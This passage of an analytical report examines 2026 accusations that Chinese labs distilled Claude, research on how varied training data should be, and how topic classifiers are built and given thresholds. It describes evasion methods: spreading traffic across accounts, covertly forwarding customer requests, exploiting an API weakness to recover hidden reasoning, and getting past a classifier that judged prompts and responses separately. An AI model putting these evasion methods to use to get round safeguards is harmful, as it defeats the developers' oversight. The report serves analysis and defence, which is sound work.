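| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | 20,000 |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, more than eleven times the February figure. Since the periods range from two weeks to three months, the totals don't reliably show which company was most active. DeepSeek had the third-largest total, but its daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. It was also far more active than in Anthropic's first account, which put its entire campaign at 150,000 exchanges.

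The totals also mix different kinds of use. Anthropic attributes to Zhipu over 3 million exchanges from ten days of June, and says Zhipu used most of them to clean up text it had already distilled. Zhipu would send a captured reasoning trace back to Claude and get a tidier version. It also had Claude score training data and write tasks with solutions. A single training example could therefore take several exchanges to produce.

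Before releasing its GLM 5.3 model, Zhipu turned public data on software vulnerabilities into hacking exercises. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to have Fable solve them but gave up because Fable's cyber safeguards interfered. It then switched to another American company's leading model as the main teacher and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade that model's answers.

Xiaomi saved conversations and coding sessions between its customers and its own MiMo models, then replayed them through Claude. The customers never saw Claude's responses. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi extended a free trial of one MiMo model to attract developers whose sessions it could replay, since most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending.

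Alibaba and others also used Claude for engineering help. Alibaba had it work on training infrastructure and model architecture, and SenseTime had it write the distillation pipeline. Such help is not distillation and takes far fewer exchanges. Anthropic does not say how many of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges were for engineering help.

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in June. Lawfare puts the figures at 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The September total covers some of the same weeks, so the two numbers should not be added. Even if all 28.8 million exchanges fell in May and early June, the September total includes another 122 million. If those all came in the next eight weeks, they averaged about 2.2 million a day, compared with 640,000 before. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled, or Anthropic later found a great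 deal of earlier traffic that it had missed.

### One wrapper, or other people's questions

The campaigns attributed to Alibaba and Moonshot collected exchanges in very different ways. Alibaba reportedly wrapped many different requests in one fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning before the final answer. The requests concerned software engineering, long agentic tasks and similar work. According to Anthropic, Alibaba converted the responses into fine-tuning data and used them for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7.

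Moonshot, by contrast, allegedly took requests from Kimi's customers, secretly forwarded them to Claude, mostly to its Opus models, and returned Claude's answers under Kimi's name. It kept at least some of these exchanges and ran a separate process to recover Claude's hidden reasoning, by exploiting a weakness in how Anthropic's API handled that reasoning between sessions. The requests covered whatever Kimi's customers needed. One customer, probably connected with the Chinese military, asked for an analysis of camera footage to see whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. An engineer building an internal system for a state-owned company sent requests that contained working passwords.

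DeepSeek is accused of doing the same more selectively. It allegedly picked out customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code and forwarded some of their requests to Claude.

Anthropic's figures make it possible to estimate how busy each account was.

| Traffic | Exchanges | Accounts | Days | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, peak day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 1 | about 860 |
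| Zhipu, cleaning traces | 770,609 | 273 | 10 | about 280 |
| Alibaba, June accusation | 28.8 million | over 25,000 | 45 | about 26 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 | about 13 |
| Moonshot, forwarded requests | nearly 300,000 | 5,380 | 10 | 5 or 6 |

On the peak day of Alibaba's campaign, each account sent an average of one request about every 100 seconds, day and night. Moonshot's accounts averaged five or six a day, fewer than many people send to a chatbot at work. Some accounts were presumably much busier than others. Because the Alibaba figure covers a peak day and the Moonshot figure covers ten days, the true difference between the two campaigns is probably smaller than the 150-fold gap in the table.

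A campaign's design does not determine these rates. Alibaba appears twice in the table, and its rate in the June accusation is about a thirtieth of its rate on the peak day. A distiller can lower the rate per account by spreading the same traffic over more accounts, although each extra account takes resources to set up. The wording is harder to disguise, because a fixed wrapper appears in every request regardless of how many accounts send the requests. Forwarded requests have no common wording unless the forwarding company adds some.

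It is not clear how much of Moonshot's total came from its customers. The 300,000 requests it forwarded over ten days are about 1% of its 23 million exchanges. Even if Moonshot had forwarded requests at that rate from May to July, forwarded requests would make up about 12% of the total. Anthropic describes the ten days as "one instance", so there may have been others. It also says Moonshot obtained traces by other means.

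Moonshot could also have forwarded requests simply to keep its service running. The Insider reports that the company was so short of computing power after K3's release that it temporarily stopped accepting new users. Forwarding requests for that reason would deceive customers and break Anthropic's rules, but it would be distillation only if Moonshot trained on the answers. The important part of the accusation is therefore Anthropic's claim that Moonshot saved some of the answers and extracted the reasoning, for which Anthropic gives no number.

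### Who was behind the accounts

Outsiders have to take Anthropic's "high confidence" in most of these attributions on trust, because the company has not published the metadata. It has good reasons to withhold the records, which contain customers' data and would show the operators how Anthropic caught them.

Proxy networks make attribution harder. Some of the accounts that carried Alibaba's traffic also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so a shared address or payment card may identify the reseller but not the customer. Anthropic has to rely on details in the requests, such as a researcher's name or a reference to an internal project. These details can be very strong evidence, but they could also show only that an employee used Claude, not that the company had decided to distil it. Lambert thought the DeepSeek activity reported in February was probably the work of a small team that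 most of the company's training staff did not know about. That explanation would be harder to believe for 12 million exchanges in two weeks, some of which came through DeepSeek's own customer service.

MiniMax's sudden change of model, cited in February, is only moderate evidence of distillation. A distiller would want outputs from the best model available, but so would ordinary customers of a proxy network, and many of them would also switch on the day of a release. The match with MiniMax's roadmap is better evidence, though Anthropic does not say how close the match was.

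Training happens on the accused company's computers, where Anthropic normally can't see it. Anthropic can sometimes see part of the process when the company uses Claude to help with the training. SenseTime, for example, had Claude launch and monitor its training runs. Anthropic may have learned in a similar way that Alibaba used Claude transcripts for particular versions of Qwen, but it does not explain how it knows.

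Anthropic also has an interest in the matter. It supports export controls on advanced chips and argues that Chinese progress doesn't prove the controls have failed, because much of that progress depends on distillation. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports the accusations alongside Anthropic's preparations to go public and the threat cheaper rivals pose to its business. These interests don't make Anthropic's figures false, and naming companies and giving exact counts would be risky without solid records.

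The government's advisory gives the accusations some support, though perhaps little of it is independent. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators with the authorities and other AI companies, so when the agencies name the same Chinese firms, they may be relying partly on Anthropic's evidence.

### Problems in the advisory

The three agencies released their advisory on 8 September, two days before Anthropic's report. They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting "billions of tokens" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the knowledge of the Chinese government. They list the models each company used and what it wanted from them. They say StepFun, for instance, wanted coding and agentic functions for its Step 4 model. The agencies also advise American companies to alter their responses to suspected distillers.

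Some of the details can't be right as written. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September. R1 appeared in January 2025, before most of the models on the list existed. DeepSeek later released updated versions of both R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those and given the wrong end date.

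The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Its licence allows anyone to download it and train on its outputs, so distilling it would count as authorised under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, but the agencies present it as part of a malicious campaign.

The agencies make a more serious claim about Kimi K3, repeating Kratsios's accusation that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Fable 5. Anthropic's report does not confirm this. It says that the Moonshot requests it describes went overwhelmingly to Opus, and that only one of its misuse cases involved a Fable or Mythos-class model. The only company it describes as targeting Fable is Zhipu, which gave up. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card in June, about five weeks before Moonshot presented K3. That left enough time to collect exchanges and fine-tune on them, but very little to use them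 earlier in training. The agencies do not explain the discrepancy. They could have intelligence that Anthropic lacks, or Moonshot could have reached Fable through a cloud platform where Anthropic sees less.

These mistakes suggest that nobody checked the lists carefully before publication, so the advisory is weak support for any specific claim about which model was distilled from which. They do not show that the campaigns are imaginary.

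### The replies from China

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the advisory the next day. National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026) summarises the statement. The ministry said that the accusation had no basis in fact or law, and that distillation is a neutral method that companies everywhere use, including American ones. It objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private businesses, and complained of a double standard, since American developers have openly distilled Chinese models. The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

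The point about American developers is true. The *OpenThoughts* project, for example, trained student models on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's QwQ, but the Chinese companies had released those models openly, so nobody needed a false identity to use them. The ministry's legal argument is stronger, at least on training on the outputs. Paying with stolen cards is a separate legal question, which the summary of the statement doesn't cover. The ministry replied before Anthropic made its claims about forwarded requests.

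Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength", AP reported in *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Beijing had responded similarly in July to claims about Kimi K3, insisting that the country's AI sector had advanced independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026).

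The accused companies have said almost nothing. Moonshot declined to comment on Anthropic's September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not answer NDTV Profit's questions, which reached them outside business hours. Alibaba did not immediately respond either, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic blocks Russian hackers, Chinese AI labs accused of misusing Claude* (2026). Their silence proves little, but none of them has given these reporters a different explanation of the traffic.

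### How much the accused companies gained

The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' model development, not just a supplement. But a large campaign shows only that a company thought the data worth collecting. Judging whether distillation is the core of its work would also require knowing how much of that work the company did without it. The agencies add that DeepSeek's much-quoted training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the real cost of the distilled data.

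Lambert took a much more moderate view in February. He estimated that MiniMax and Moonshot had collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He considered that a substantial amount that could meaningfully improve a model's later stages of training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He would not call distillation "a crucial factor" in what these companies achieve after pretraining.

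His reasons are partly technical. Adding a teacher's outputs to a training set sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons researchers don't fully understand, so a company that copies successfully still has to do research. Reinforcement learning at scale also requires the student to generate its own attempts, which takes most of the computing power, and text from Claude can't replace those attempts. But Lambert says that distillation can give a very large boost in an area where a company has no training pipeline of its own. It also lets developers with few chips rent more computing power, since the provider's processors produce the data.

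The September figures weaken part of Lambert's argument. If each of the 190 million exchanges contained as many tokens as he assumed, the total would be about 2 to 5 trillion, and DeepSeek's share would no longer be negligible. But that total would overstate the data's value, because much of Zhipu's traffic was cleaning and, as Lambert notes, developers often generate many tokens to get a few good ones. DeepSeek fine-tuned R1 on only about 4 billion tokens.

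Anthropic claims more than Lambert does. It says distillation in its own research brought "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agentic work with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It also found that a distilled model could help achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the exchanges contained little about those subjects. Either result would be important, but Anthropic's report includes no measurements for them. Because both come from Anthropic's own research, they don't directly show how much Qwen or Kimi improved.

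CNAS (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives a theoretical reason to expect large gains from distillation. A developer improves a model in rounds. Fine-tuning lets the model solve harder problems, reinforcement learning on those problems teaches it better strategies, and the results improve the training data for the next model. A distiller can start from the results of many such rounds without running them. This is a good argument that distillation saves time. But once the student has caught up on a skill, its developer has to run further rounds itself, and Lambert thinks Chinese companies are already very good at reinforcement learning.

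Some American officials go further. On the day the advisory appeared, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said, "The Chinese distill our models and they can never get ahead of us." Lambert had already given an example of a student model overtaking the teacher available to it. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one time ahead of the larger Opus, and he attributes much of Sonnet's strength to distillation from early versions of Opus. But he thinks Chinese models are unlikely to overtake American ones this way.

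The possible causes of Kimi K3's performance are hard to separate. Kratsios attributed the model to distillation, but he also accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips, probably to train its models. If both claims are true, the chips may account for much of K3's performance, and so may the innovations that other researchers praised. A student model's skill at coding does not show where it learned to code. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open models are now strong enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT at all.

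Sokhansanj urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict anything. The most direct test would be to train the same model with and without the disputed data and compare the results. Only the accused companies could run this test with the data they collected. Others could run a similar test with a comparable open model and a set of Claude's responses, if Anthropic permitted it.

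## Why a copying developer wants varied outputs

How much a student model gains from a set of exchanges depends partly on how varied they are. But researchers use "diversity" for at least three properties of a training set, and a distiller can want only one of them.

### Subjects, tasks and answers

Subject variety means the prompts cover many topics, such as tax law, cooking and chemistry. Task variety means the distiller asks for many kinds of work within one capability. In programming, for example, a distiller might ask for a new function, a fix for a broken one, a set of tests, and an explanation of someone else's code. Answer variety means the distiller sends the same question several times and collects different responses.

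Suppose three distillers each collect 16,000 exchanges. Alice asks for summaries of 16,000 newspaper articles from every section of the paper, so her prompts cover hundreds of subjects but all set the same task. Bob sends 16,000 different programming jobs, which cover one subject but many tasks. Carol sends 1,000 maths problems 16 times each, so most of the variety in her data is in the answers. Real campaigns can be just as lopsided. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude tidy up hundreds of thousands of captured reasoning traces, which is a single task whatever the traces were about.

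Answers to the same question can differ in wording or in approach. If one response works out 17 × 24 by adding 340 and 68, a second might do the same sum in different words, or it might take 17 × 25 = 425 and subtract 17. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) separates these two kinds of variety and reports that models did better at maths when a fixed number of attempts covered four approaches instead of one, with gains of 5% to more than 10%. Those gains came from choosing among several attempts at the time of answering, so training on several approaches may not have the same effect.

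### Coverage

The main theoretical reason to want varied prompts is a short inequality. Let P(x) be the share of prompt x among the prompts that the finished student will receive, and Q(x) its share among prompts of the kind used for training. Let e(x) be the student's error on that prompt, for example the probability that it answers wrongly. The student's average error in use is then

E(P) = Σₓ P(x) e(x) = Σₓ [P(x)/Q(x)] Q(x) e(x) ≤ C × Σₓ Q(x) e(x) = C × E(Q)

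where C is the largest value of P(x)/Q(x). The second expression multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), and the third replaces every ratio with the largest one. So the average error in use is at most C times the average error on prompts like those in the training set. If users send a kind of prompt that the distiller never sends, C is infinite and the inequality gives no limit at all.

For example, suppose users' requests fall into 100 task types, each with a 1% share under P. The distiller favours ten of them and spreads the rest of the data evenly over the other ninety.

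| Share of data on the ten favoured types | P/Q for those ten | P/Q for the other ninety |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (even training) | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 9 |
| 99% | 0.10 | 90 |

Suppose the student gets 2% of prompts wrong when they are drawn in the same proportions as its training data. If that data was spread evenly across prompt types, the student also gets 2% wrong in use. If half the data went to the ten favoured types, it gets at most 3.6% wrong. If 99% did, the limit is 180%, which guarantees nothing. The error in use really can be very high in that case. A student that answers the ten favoured types perfectly and fails at everything else would get only 1% of prompts like its training data wrong, but 90% wrong in use.

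The table also shows that a distiller does not need data spread perfectly evenly across tasks. Giving half the data to a tenth of the tasks less than doubles the limit. The ratio becomes large only when most kinds of request get almost no data.

The same lopsided data can be nearly ideal for a student model built for one narrow task. If users send only the ten favoured types, each type makes up 10% of P and 9.9% of Q, and C is about 1.01. So the distiller has to decide what the student is for before deciding how varied the prompts should be.

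The inequality assumes that learning to answer one type of prompt teaches the student nothing about the others, but a student that learns to check its arithmetic in physics will probably also check it in accounting. It also takes E(Q) as given, but spreading a fixed budget more evenly can raise it. If 100,000 exchanges are spread evenly, the student gets 1,000 examples of every type. In the most concentrated set, it gets 9,900 examples of each favoured type and about 11 of each of the others. If each task takes 5,000 examples to learn, the evenly trained student would be poor at everything. Only experiments can show how much learning transfers between tasks and how many examples students need.

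### Broad data and a narrow test

An early experiment found that student models improved mainly on what their training data covered. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues built two training sets from ChatGPT's outputs in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). For the narrow set, they took ten questions from Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions such as who sang a particular song, and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style, with answers.

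The broad set contained about 50,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online, 27,000 answers from a public dataset comparing ChatGPT with people, and 10,000 exchanges from chatbots on Discord servers. It was varied by the usual measures. On a word-overlap scale from 0 to 100%, queries scored an average of only 8% against the most similar other query.

The researchers fine-tuned two sizes of Meta's LLaMA on each set and tested them on Natural Questions, where ChatGPT scored 31.

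| Student | Before training | After the broad set | After the narrow set |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The narrow set closed seven points of the eleven-point gap between the larger student and ChatGPT. The broad set had more than ten times as many examples and made both students worse. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the decline to a mismatch between conversational training data and the test. Some of the loss probably comes from format, because the test accepts only an exact answer of a few words, and a student that has learned to chat may give the answer within a paragraph. A set of very different queries can still have few examples of the kind that a given test uses.

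The broad set did teach style very well. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, LLaMA did the same 13% of the time before training on the broad data and 81% of the time after training on 150 million tokens of it. A second answer from ChatGPT was also a list 83% of the time. A student can learn the teacher's style from almost any prompts because nearly every response contains some of it, but a fact about a baseball team appears only in the few responses that mention it. This is why crowd workers rated about 70% of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, while scores on tests of knowledge and programming stayed flat or fell.

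These results are now three years old, and they came from weak student models that had no long reasoning traces to learn from. DeepSeek's distilled models later made large gains in maths and programming, so the "false promise" in the title was too pessimistic as a general forecast. Gudibande and colleagues did expect better pretrained models to help, and they thought matching ChatGPT broadly would take a far larger and more diverse dataset.

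### Measuring variety

In *Prismatic Synthesis*, Jung, Han and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the variety of training data and isolate its effect. They had a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model write 1.5 million maths problems with solutions, then drew many subsets of 10,000, 50,000 or 100,000 examples with different amounts of variety. Quality should have been about the same in every subset, since one model wrote all the problems in the same way. They fine-tuned a separate small Llama model on each subset and tested it on seven maths benchmarks that did not resemble the original problems. Including a parallel experiment on judging whether one sentence follows from another, they trained more than 300 models.

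Their measure of variety, called G-Vendi, compares what examples would teach. For each example, a small model computes a gradient, which is the direction in which training on that example would push the model's parameters. Two examples with the same gradient teach the same lesson, even if one concerns apples and the other trains. The researchers shortened each gradient to 1,024 numbers and worked out how much of the variation among them lay along each independent direction. If λᵢ is the share along direction i, then

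G-Vendi = exp(−Σᵢ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is roughly the number of different lessons in the set. If the lessons spread evenly over n directions, every λ is 1/n and the score is n. If 90% of the variation lies along one direction and 10% along another, the score is 1.38, only slightly more than the score of 1 for a single lesson.

Among maths sets of 100,000 examples, the rank correlation between this score and the student's results on unfamiliar benchmarks was 0.90. For another measure, which compared the meanings of the texts, the correlation was 0.75. Some varied sets of 10,000 examples led to better results than less varied sets ten times larger. But on tests that resembled the original problems, size mattered more and variety less. We would expect this from the coverage inequality, because when the test looks like the training data, P/Q is close to 1 everywhere and more examples are the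 main way to reduce the error.

Jung and colleagues then compared task variety with subject variety. They had the Qwen model write maths problems based on a few sample problems and a persona, a short description of an imaginary person. The first set drew on 10,000 sample problems and 100 personas, and the second on 100 sample problems and 10,000 personas. With 50,000 examples from each, students trained on the first set averaged 63.5 on the unfamiliar tests and those trained on the second averaged 42.1, although the second set scored slightly higher on the measure of diversity based on meaning. A problem about a beekeeper's hives and one about a nurse's shifts have different subjects, but both may need the same two multiplications.

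This is good evidence that changing the story around a problem adds little when the student model's job is maths. All seven tests were also maths, so it doesn't show that subjects never matter. A student meant for another subject, such as beekeeping, still needs some knowledge of that subject.

The researchers also used gradients to produce data. They grouped the existing problems by gradient, generated new problems, and kept only those that fell into the sparser groups. Trained on a million examples from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, their 7-billion-parameter student averaged 75.3 on seven maths tests. DeepSeek's distilled student of the same size averaged 72.8, although its teacher was about twenty times larger. The comparison is suggestive but imperfect, because only about half of DeepSeek's 800,000 examples were maths.

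Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Macro to Micro*, studied general assistants instead. They collected 117,000 prompts from public datasets and had one 70-billion-parameter model answer all of them. They then built training sets of fixed size, from the least to the most varied they could make, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama student on each. They varied the sets by topic, by tags for what a prompt was about or asked for, and by the number of different mid-frequency words. A judge model compared each student's answers with those of a student trained on 10,000 random examples, on a scale where 50 means a tie. The table shows how many points a student gained between the least and the most varied set, based on the study's fitted trend lines.

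| Examples | Topics of prompts | Tags on prompts | Words in prompts | Words in responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +4.9 | −5.5 | +5.4 |
| 20,000 | +1.7 | +3.8 | −2.8 | +6.7 |
| 30,000 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +10.1 |

More topics helped a little and more tags helped more, but both effects shrank as the sets grew. A likely reason is that even the least varied set of 30,000 prompts already included most common requests. Unusual words in the prompts hurt, while varied words in the responses helped most. Li and colleagues explain that fine-tuning normally trains the student to predict only the response, so variety can help most there. On this evidence, a distiller should want varied outputs, and should want varied prompts mainly as a way to get them.

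The large effect in the last column should be interpreted with caution. Responses with more distinct words may just be longer, and judge models often give longer answers higher scores. The judge model also wrote the training responses, so students may have scored higher for sounding like it, though that resemblance may be part of what a distiller wants.

### A thousand examples, or two good sources

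Other experiments suggest that variety is overrated. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from Google's closed Gemini model. They started with 59,029 questions from 16 sources and removed those that were badly formatted or that either of two Qwen models could solve. From the remaining 24,496, they repeatedly picked one of 50 domains at random and then a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. They compared the result with other ways of choosing questions.

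| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 spread evenly over domains, easy or hard | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

MATH500 is a set of competition maths problems, and GPQA Diamond is a set of hard science questions. Training on the 1,000 chosen examples worked about as well as training on all 59,000. On AIME, spreading the examples over domains without regard to difficulty did worse than choosing them at random, but it did slightly better on the other two tests. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there was just three correct answers, eight against eleven.

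The successful set was also spread over domains, and the important difference was that its questions were hard. The experiment therefore shows that variety cannot make up for easy questions, not that variety is useless. Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that the student had already learned to reason in pretraining and that the thousand examples only activated the ability. All the tests were in maths and science, so the result is weak evidence about whether 1,000 examples would be enough for a general assistant. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800 times more data, scored far higher on AIME.

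The small training set also took far more than 1,000 exchanges to build. The researchers had Gemini answer all 59,000 questions before choosing which ones to keep, partly because they used the length of its traces to judge difficulty.

Guha and colleagues ranked sources of programming questions using their single-source tests, then built sets of 31,600 examples from the best one, two, four, eight or sixteen. They tested the student models on programming, maths and science. The overall average was 39.9 with one source, 41.3 with two, 38.6 with four, 37.0 with eight and 36.4 with sixteen. Training on maths and science questions gave similar results, and they concluded that quality mattered more than the variety gained by mixing sources.

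For a developer choosing among real sources, this is sensible advice. But it doesn't isolate the effect of variety, because each added source was worse than the ones before it. On programming tests, students trained on the best single source scored 27.5, and those trained on the worst scored 7.0. A set drawn from sixteen sources was therefore both more varied and lower in quality. A fairer test would add sources of equal quality. The number of sources is also an imperfect measure of variety, since one collection of competition problems may call for more kinds of reasoning than several web forums together.

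### Many answers to few questions

The strongest evidence against wanting many different prompts comes from experiments that used fewer questions and collected more answers to each. Guha and colleagues kept their science sets at 31,600 examples and varied the number of answers per question. With exact duplicates removed, students trained on one, four and sixteen answers per question averaged 35.0, 35.8 and 36.2 across all tests, with standard errors of around half a point. Sixteen answers per question, which required only about 2,000 questions, therefore did at least as well as one.

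Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) took this much further in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to generate sets of answers to maths problems, ranging from 16,000 problems answered four times each to 500 problems answered 128 times each. They kept only the correct responses and fine-tuned four different student models on each set. Average scores on five maths benchmarks were almost the same across this range.

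This is surprising from a statistical point of view. Suppose a distiller can afford N exchanges and collects k answers to each of N/k questions. If B measures how much the lesson differs from question to question, and W how much it differs between answers to the same question, the variance of the average lesson in the data is

(kB + W) / N

Sampling more answers per question never reduces this. If B and W were equal, going from 4 answers per question to 128 would make the variance about 26 times larger, yet the students did no worse. Either most of these maths problems teach much the same thing, or 500 of them are enough for the differences to average out.

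Yu and colleagues argue that student models mainly learn a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going, rather than the facts in any particular solution. In support, they report that students trained only on traces that ended in wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of students trained on correct traces on maths tests.

Their students also improved at subjects absent from the training data. After training on correct solutions to maths problems, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student went from an average of 23.7 to 34.7 on tests of general knowledge, science and programming. An 8-billion-parameter Llama went from 25.7 to 32.2. The Qwen model had not been trained to follow instructions, so part of its gain may come from learning to present an answer properly. This is less likely for the Llama model, which had already been trained to follow instructions.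 The coverage inequality ignores this transfer between subjects, so a student can do much better outside its training data than the inequality guarantees.

Even among equally varied prompts, some improve a student more than others. *DeltaPrompts* (2026) examines students that answer questions about charts and other images. It compares equally varied sets of 500 to 10,000 prompts, some made up of prompts on which teacher and student give different answers and others of prompts on which they agree. Students kept improving as they received more of the prompts that produced disagreement, but soon stopped improving when given more of the others. In terms of coverage, adding prompts that the student already answers correctly lowers its average error on the training data without improving its answers in use.

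However, choosing for disagreement reduced measured variety by up to 29.4% in existing datasets, presumably because a student's weaknesses cluster in a few areas. A distiller who concentrates on those weaknesses may have to look for new prompts to restore the variety.

This result seems to conflict with another of Yu and colleagues' findings, that students improve even when they train only on problems they can already solve at least seven times out of eight. But Yu and colleagues used pretrained models that had not yet learned long reasoning, and such a student can learn a lot about method from a problem it already gets right. The student in *DeltaPrompts* was already a reasoning model, so when its answer matched the teacher's, it probably had less left to learn. If so, a distiller can start with almost any decent problems but has to become more selective as the student improves.

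### What each kind of student needs

A developer building a general assistant needs prompts that vary in both subject and task. Style and habits of reasoning carry over from a fairly small set of prompts, but facts and unfamiliar formats carry over much less, as LLaMA's results on Natural Questions show. Each type of prompt should also be about as common in training as it will be in use. Collecting real users' requests is the easiest way to achieve this, because nobody has to list the types of task. This would give a developer a good reason to replay its own customers' sessions through a rival's model, as Anthropic accuses Xiaomi of doing.

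Covering many subjects to train a single skill is mostly a waste of money. A distiller who wants a student model to improve at maths should look for problems that need different kinds of reasoning and are hard enough for that model. If good problems run out, collecting several answers to each works nearly as well as adding new problems, at least on the evidence from maths and science. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reaches a compatible theoretical result, that in a simplified mathematical model of reasoning the best training tasks are diverse, relevant and sufficiently hard. The relevance condition is important because it rules out variety for its own sake.

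Neither developer especially needs prompts about AI research. Suppose that 1% of an assistant's users ask about it. If the distiller leaves the subject out, the ratio P/Q is infinite and the coverage inequality gives no limit. But even a student that got every such question wrong would have an average error only one percentage point higher than a student that got them all right. The real increase would usually be smaller, because much of AI research consists of programming and mathematics, which the distiller probably collects anyway.

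Researchers study distillation with correspondingly ordinary prompts. Jiang used 3,000 maths problems, 3,000 programming tasks and 4,000 open-ended requests, such as creative writing and summaries. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) drew the prompts for its simulated attacks from twelve public datasets, including chatbot conversations, trivia, school science and common-sense questions about everyday situations. None of the datasets is devoted to AI research, though one, MMLU, has a machine-learning exam among its 57 subjects. A topic classifier would flag very little in either collection.

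A distiller who wants a student model only for AI research is the exception, because prompts about AI research would be among the most relevant training data available.

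## What safeguards on AI research topics look for

A topic classifier is a model that reads an exchange and estimates whether it concerns a restricted subject. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with separate restrictions on help with building frontier language models and on distillation. Both target competitors, and some news reports treated them as a single measure. Anthropic's fullest account of how it builds topic classifiers is about biology, but the method does not depend on the subject.

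### How developers build a topic classifier

The developer first writes down what the classifier should and should not flag. Anthropic calls this document a constitution, and rewrote the one for biology in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the boundary is hard to draw because harmful and useful work can look alike. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A simple rule against isolating toxins would have blocked this research.

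The developer then turns the rules into training examples, each labelled 1 if the exchange is in scope and 0 if it is not. A question about how vaccines work would get a 0, and a request for help making a virus more contagious would get a 1. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small Claude models to recognise in-scope exchanges, using synthetic examples based on a constitution about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

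Their cheapest classifier is a single formula, called a linear probe. It uses numbers that the main model computes anyway as it processes text:

p = σ(w · ψ + b)

Here ψ is the list of those internal numbers at a given token, w is a list of weights learned from the labelled examples, and b is a constant. The function σ converts the result to a probability. One odd word can produce a high p by accident, so in training the researchers averaged the value inside the brackets over a run of consecutive tokens.

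A classifier's effectiveness also depends on which text it sees. Anthropic's earlier system checked prompts and responses separately, and testers got past it by having the model write responses that made sense only alongside the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads the two together. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to the old system and 2 in 226,000 to the new one, about half the rate. Because they found only two in the new system, the true improvement could be considerably larger or smaller.

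### Misses and false alarms

A classifier produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which the system acts. Suppose users ask 10,000 biology questions, of which 100 are in scope. The results might look like this (the figures are invented).

| Threshold | In-scope questions caught | In-scope questions missed | Harmless questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 10 |
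| 0.5 | 90 | 10 | 200 |
| 0.1 | 99 | 1 | 3,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 catches nine more dangerous questions but blocks 2,800 more harmless ones. A developer might accept that tradeoff if one missed question could help someone build a biological weapon, but it is harder to justify if a miss only gives useful advice to an engineer at a rival company.

Cunningham and colleagues set their main threshold by limiting false alarms. They ran the classifier on WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and chose the score that only 0.1% of the conversations exceeded. That threshold also determined how many misses they had to accept.

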